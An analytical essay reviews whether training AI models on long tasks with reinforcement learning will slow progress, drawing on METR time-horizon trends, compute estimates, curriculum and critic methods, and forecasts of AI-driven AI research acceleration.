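Ord also estimated how much more RL compute better results require. When OpenAI announced o1, it published two charts of scores on AIME, a math competition. A hundredfold increase in RL compute raised the score from about 33 to 66 percent, while the same increase in the compute used to answer questions raised it from about 20 to 80 percent. Scores rose roughly half as steeply with RL compute, so Ord concluded that going from 20 to 80 percent by RL alone would take 10,000 times as much of it. (Calculating from the rounded scores gives about 4,300 times.) Later curves for o3 were broadly consistent with his estimate.

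### Task lengths have grown faster

The usual evidence against a slowdown is METR's time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. Experts attempt the tasks to establish how long each takes a person, and METR fits a curve to each model's success rate at different task lengths. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

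Time horizons have doubled about every 196 days since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR (2026) revised its estimate of the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. The new estimate is within the old one's uncertainty range, which extended down to 129 days.

| Model | Release | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | About 1.5 hours |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2.3 hours |
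| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week |

The last entry comes from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, which added much longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) gives the current doubling time as roughly 3.6 months, or tenfold growth a year, which fits the table. If time horizons had doubled every seven months after o3, they would have reached about 8 hours by September 2026.

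Forecasters who knew the trend still guessed too low. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, after the result for Opus 4.6, she called that forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

In spring 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel offered prizes for answers to several questions about AI, including what the argument for a slowdown had missed. According to *Blog prize for the big questions about AI*, people had expected progress to slow because longer tasks should reduce the reward signal per FLOP, and because developers could not quickly repeat the enormous increase in RL compute between GPT-4 and o3. Yet progress seemed as fast as ever.

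### Skills that carry over from short tasks

Models may not need many attempts at long tasks, because they could learn most of what they need from short ones. If a model gets each step right 99 percent of the time, it completes a 69-step task half the time. At 99.9 percent, it completes a 693-step task equally often. A model could in principle gain that reliability by training on short tasks, although it learns little per attempt from a task it nearly always completes.

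Sean Goedecke, a software engineer, suggests that models may also have learned to persist at long tasks. *Why hasn't longer-horizon training slowed AI progress?* describes an Apple experiment in which models failed long Tower of Hanoi puzzles because, after working out that the solution needed hundreds of moves, they did not attempt it. A model that fails for this reason might improve a lot with fairly little training. Goedecke calls this a pet theory, and no controlled test supports it.

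In one small experiment, training on short tasks transferred poorly to longer ones. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) reports on a model with 1.7 billion weights, fine-tuned on worked examples of four-step tasks. The model completed every four-step task, a quarter of the eight-step tasks and none of the 16-step tasks. Accumulated errors don't fully explain this, because even when all the earlier steps were correct, the model chose the right next action only 69 percent of the time in eight-step tasks and 50 percent in 16-step tasks. Training directly on the longer tasks changed the result. Larger models trained on many kinds of task may transfer better, but this experiment is a reason not to assume that models will learn to do long tasks without training on them.

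### Splitting long tasks up

Developers can also reduce the horizon, meaning the number of decisions between the start of an attempt and its reward. This could matter a great deal because, as *h1* (2025) shows, an untrained model gets every step of a long task right so rarely that nearly every attempt scores zero. A curriculum starts with short tasks and adds steps once the model has mastered the earlier ones, so each stage adds only a little that is new.

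*h1* proves that, in a simplified model, direct training needs exponentially more attempts than a curriculum as tasks get longer. The curriculum is equivalent to rewarding every step. The proof assumes that each step is a separate skill and that training on earlier steps doesn't change it. Real projects are more complicated, since a poor decision on the first day may look fine until the fifth.

*R-Horizon* (2025) builds long training problems by linking short ones, so that a later problem depends on an earlier answer. These problems are easy to make and train a model to keep track of intermediate results, but they probably teach it less about planning a long project. METR makes a related distinction in its tests by not counting a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at once.

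Training can also begin with pieces of long attempts. *KLong* (2026) describes an agent that first learns from long worked examples cut into sections, then trains with RL under gradually longer time limits. The agent did much better than strong baselines on very long tasks. *Elastic Horizon* (2026) automatically adjusts the permitted length of attempts as the model learns. It also cites earlier work in which large fixed limits made training unstable and gradual increases helped.

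Good evidence therefore supports using horizon reduction to get a model started on long tasks. The method saves less time at the end of training, because the last stage of a curriculum still consists of full-length attempts.

### Rewards before the end of a task

A model could learn sooner if it got some reward before an attempt ended. A critic, like the one in PPO, can provide such rewards by predicting how the attempt will turn out. Taylor and Taylor (2026) argue in *Scaling to Long Horizons* that a critic lets training continue without waiting for the outcome. Their company, General Reasoning, normally accepts rollouts up to eight updates old, a limit that attempts lasting weeks would soon exceed.

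A critic's ability to reduce noise also matters more in long tasks. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) explains that the same action can lead to different final scores in different attempts, and that this variance can grow exponentially with task length.

A critic's mistakes are also harder to catch in long tasks. For a new kind of month-long project, nobody can check the critic's early estimates until some projects have finished. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-task agents, finds that training is moving towards rewards for individual steps, so developers evidently think these rewards help. But the survey also concludes that no theory yet predicts how performance declines as tasks get longer.

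### More efficient reinforcement learning

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord. It accepts that much of the gain from RL comes from models learning to reason for longer, but questions the 10,000-fold estimate because OpenAI's charts had few points and no numbers on the compute axis. OpenAI also had little reason to economize on RL when it was a small part of the total cost.

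Better methods can also change the slope. Epoch AI points to a much smaller experiment in which an improved method gained more than twice as many points as GRPO from each increase in compute. Doubling the slope would halve the number of tenfold increases in Ord's estimate, reducing the required increase in compute from 10,000-fold to 100-fold.

Researchers continue to develop methods for long attempts. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (Cai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) addresses how small differences between the old and current models compound over a long rollout. It reports improvements over GRPO of up to 48 percent on math and 12 percent on coding.

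Models can also learn to do the same work in fewer tokens, which makes it faster and cheaper. Epoch AI compares two models that scored about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. One used about 43 million output tokens in April 2025, and the other about 5 million in December. If both made the same number of attempts, the later model's average attempt was less than one-eighth as long.

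Goedecke adds that fixing bugs may matter as much as new ideas, because an arithmetic error in a training system can waste a lot of compute without anybody noticing. This is plausible, but outsiders can't measure the effect. Efficiency seems the best-supported answer to Ord's calculations, although most published evidence comes from math and coding.

### A shift of compute that can happen only once

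RL also started out using very little compute. If it uses 1 percent as much compute as pretraining, multiplying it by ten adds only 9 percent to the total. If the two stages use equal amounts, multiplying RL by ten makes the total 5.5 times as large. Developers could therefore scale up RL for a while without adding much to total training compute, even if each FLOP improved the model very little.

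Disclosed RL compute rose from under 4 percent of pretraining compute to more than half of the total for some models, which fits this explanation. The explanation also accounts well for rapid progress in 2024 and 2025. It implies that progress should slow once RL takes a large share of compute, and some forecasters expected the doubling time to return to seven months in 2026 or 2027.

METR's November figures show no such return. Either the leading developers still had room to shift more compute to RL, or efficiency gains and growing budgets have made up for the loss. The largest companies don't publish what share of their compute goes to RL, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart.

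### How far to trust the measures

Charts of AI time horizons may hide a slowdown in progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks that take a person 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This could exaggerate progress while models were crossing the range from two to 30 minutes, but it can't explain the growth since o3, because o3 was already past that range.

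*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times. This changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent, but individual time horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. One untested bias is that METR's harder tasks may have gone to more skilled people, which could affect the trend itself.

The choice of tasks is a more serious problem. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and math, where a program can check the answer and RL is easiest to use. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests.

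Tests on real work had similar results. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard for an employee. In Taylor and Taylor's simulated season of football betting, every frontier model tested lost money on average.

Ord had predicted something like this, suggesting that RL could take models very far on the tasks developers train them for but improve them less generally than pretraining did. If so, a slowdown would show up first in work with slow or unclear feedback, which METR's main trend barely covers. The record is good evidence against a general slowdown on checkable tasks of up to about a week, but much weaker evidence about work such as choosing a research direction or running a company.

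### Retraining and AI that does AI research

The same dispute arises over an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation builds a better one faster than the last. Even if these systems were brilliant researchers, they would have to wait for each new model to train.

Forethought's research note *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch* (2025) estimates how much retraining slows the acceleration of AI progress. Forethought starts from a rough estimate that software efficiency must double about five times before the pace of progress doubles. Retraining adds a sixth doubling, which developers use to train an equally good model in half the time. Progress still accelerates, but each doubling of the pace takes about 20 percent longer.

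Forethought notes that the result depends on being able to parallelize training, and that retraining could otherwise cause a much longer delay. In the worked example, a 150-day run has a floor of 48 days. If better software helped only in the way extra chips do, halving the run to 75 days would take a 3.8-fold gain, or nearly two doublings instead of one, and a second halving would be impossible because it would go below the floor. Software could lower the floor by reducing the number of updates or generating each rollout faster, and AI researchers could remove some of the waiting for human decisions.

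Forethought also built a simple simulation in which software efficiency initially doubles about once a month. The next table shows how long capabilities take to become infinite in the simulation. In reality, they would reach some other limit instead.

| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | Retraining, starting from 30-day runs | Retraining, starting from 100-day runs |
|---|---|---|---|
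| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The delays are larger here because the simulation begins with long training runs and very fast research. In the 20 percent estimate, developers have already shortened their runs by that point. Forethought concludes that an explosion lasting less than ten months is unlikely unless training runs first get shorter or developers can improve models substantially without retraining them. Better tools, prompts, fine-tuning and further RL on an existing base model all provide such improvements.

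In a later article, Forethought considered whether AI would need years to collect millions of examples of every job, many of them long. It looked for strong data bottlenecks and doubted they would stop progress from accelerating.

In November 2026, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which provided evidence from inside a developer. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributed most of the acceleration to work done by AI and saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. But EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence for the cause,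 and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the doubling as evidence against the strongest bottleneck views, which hold that more research labour hardly helps unless compute for experiments grows just as fast. The doubling doesn't rule out weaker versions, since compute could become a bottleneck later and some improvements may appear only in larger training runs. Davidson thinks an explosion is more likely than before but far from inevitable.

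The assessment covers a period when people still did part of the research. In a separate evaluation, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research. As other delays disappear, waiting for training runs takes up a larger share of the remaining time, so a twofold acceleration so far is weak evidence about whether a tenfold one is possible.

### Signs that the limit has begun to bind

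A time horizon measures how long tasks take people, and METR says agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. Suppose agents work five times as fast as people, and a developer trains on tasks as long as the model's time horizon. The next table shows how many cycles of attempting such a task and learning from the result would fit into a 90-day run.

| Time horizon | Length of one attempt | Successive cycles in 90 days |
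|---|---|---|
| 40 hours | 8 hours | 270 |
| 400 hours | 80 hours | 27 |
| 4,000 hours | 33 days | 2 |

At the current rate, each row comes about a year after the one above. The rows aren't predictions of when progress will stop, because models can learn from shorter tasks and critics, and agents may get faster. But they suggest that recent progress is a weak test of the argument, since most attempts so far have been short enough to repeat hundreds of times.

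If longer tasks begin to slow AI progress, time horizons should grow more slowly while scores on short tasks keep rising. A slowdown on tasks of every length would instead suggest a shortage of compute, data or ideas. One disappointing model wouldn't be enough to show a slowdown, since a 2.3-fold error in its estimated time horizon equals about four months of growth. Several in a row would be more convincing, especially if compute budgets were still growing at their usual rate.

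Developers could see the slowdown earlier in their own records. Training updates per day would fall as rollouts lengthened, and researchers would spend more of each project waiting for results. At a company where AI does most of the research, agents would keep improving at individual research tasks while the overall pace of progress levelled off.

The most direct test is to add chips. If progress speeds up again, compute was the bottleneck. If the extra chips sit idle or go to other projects while the same experiments take just as long, the delay came from steps that have to run in order.
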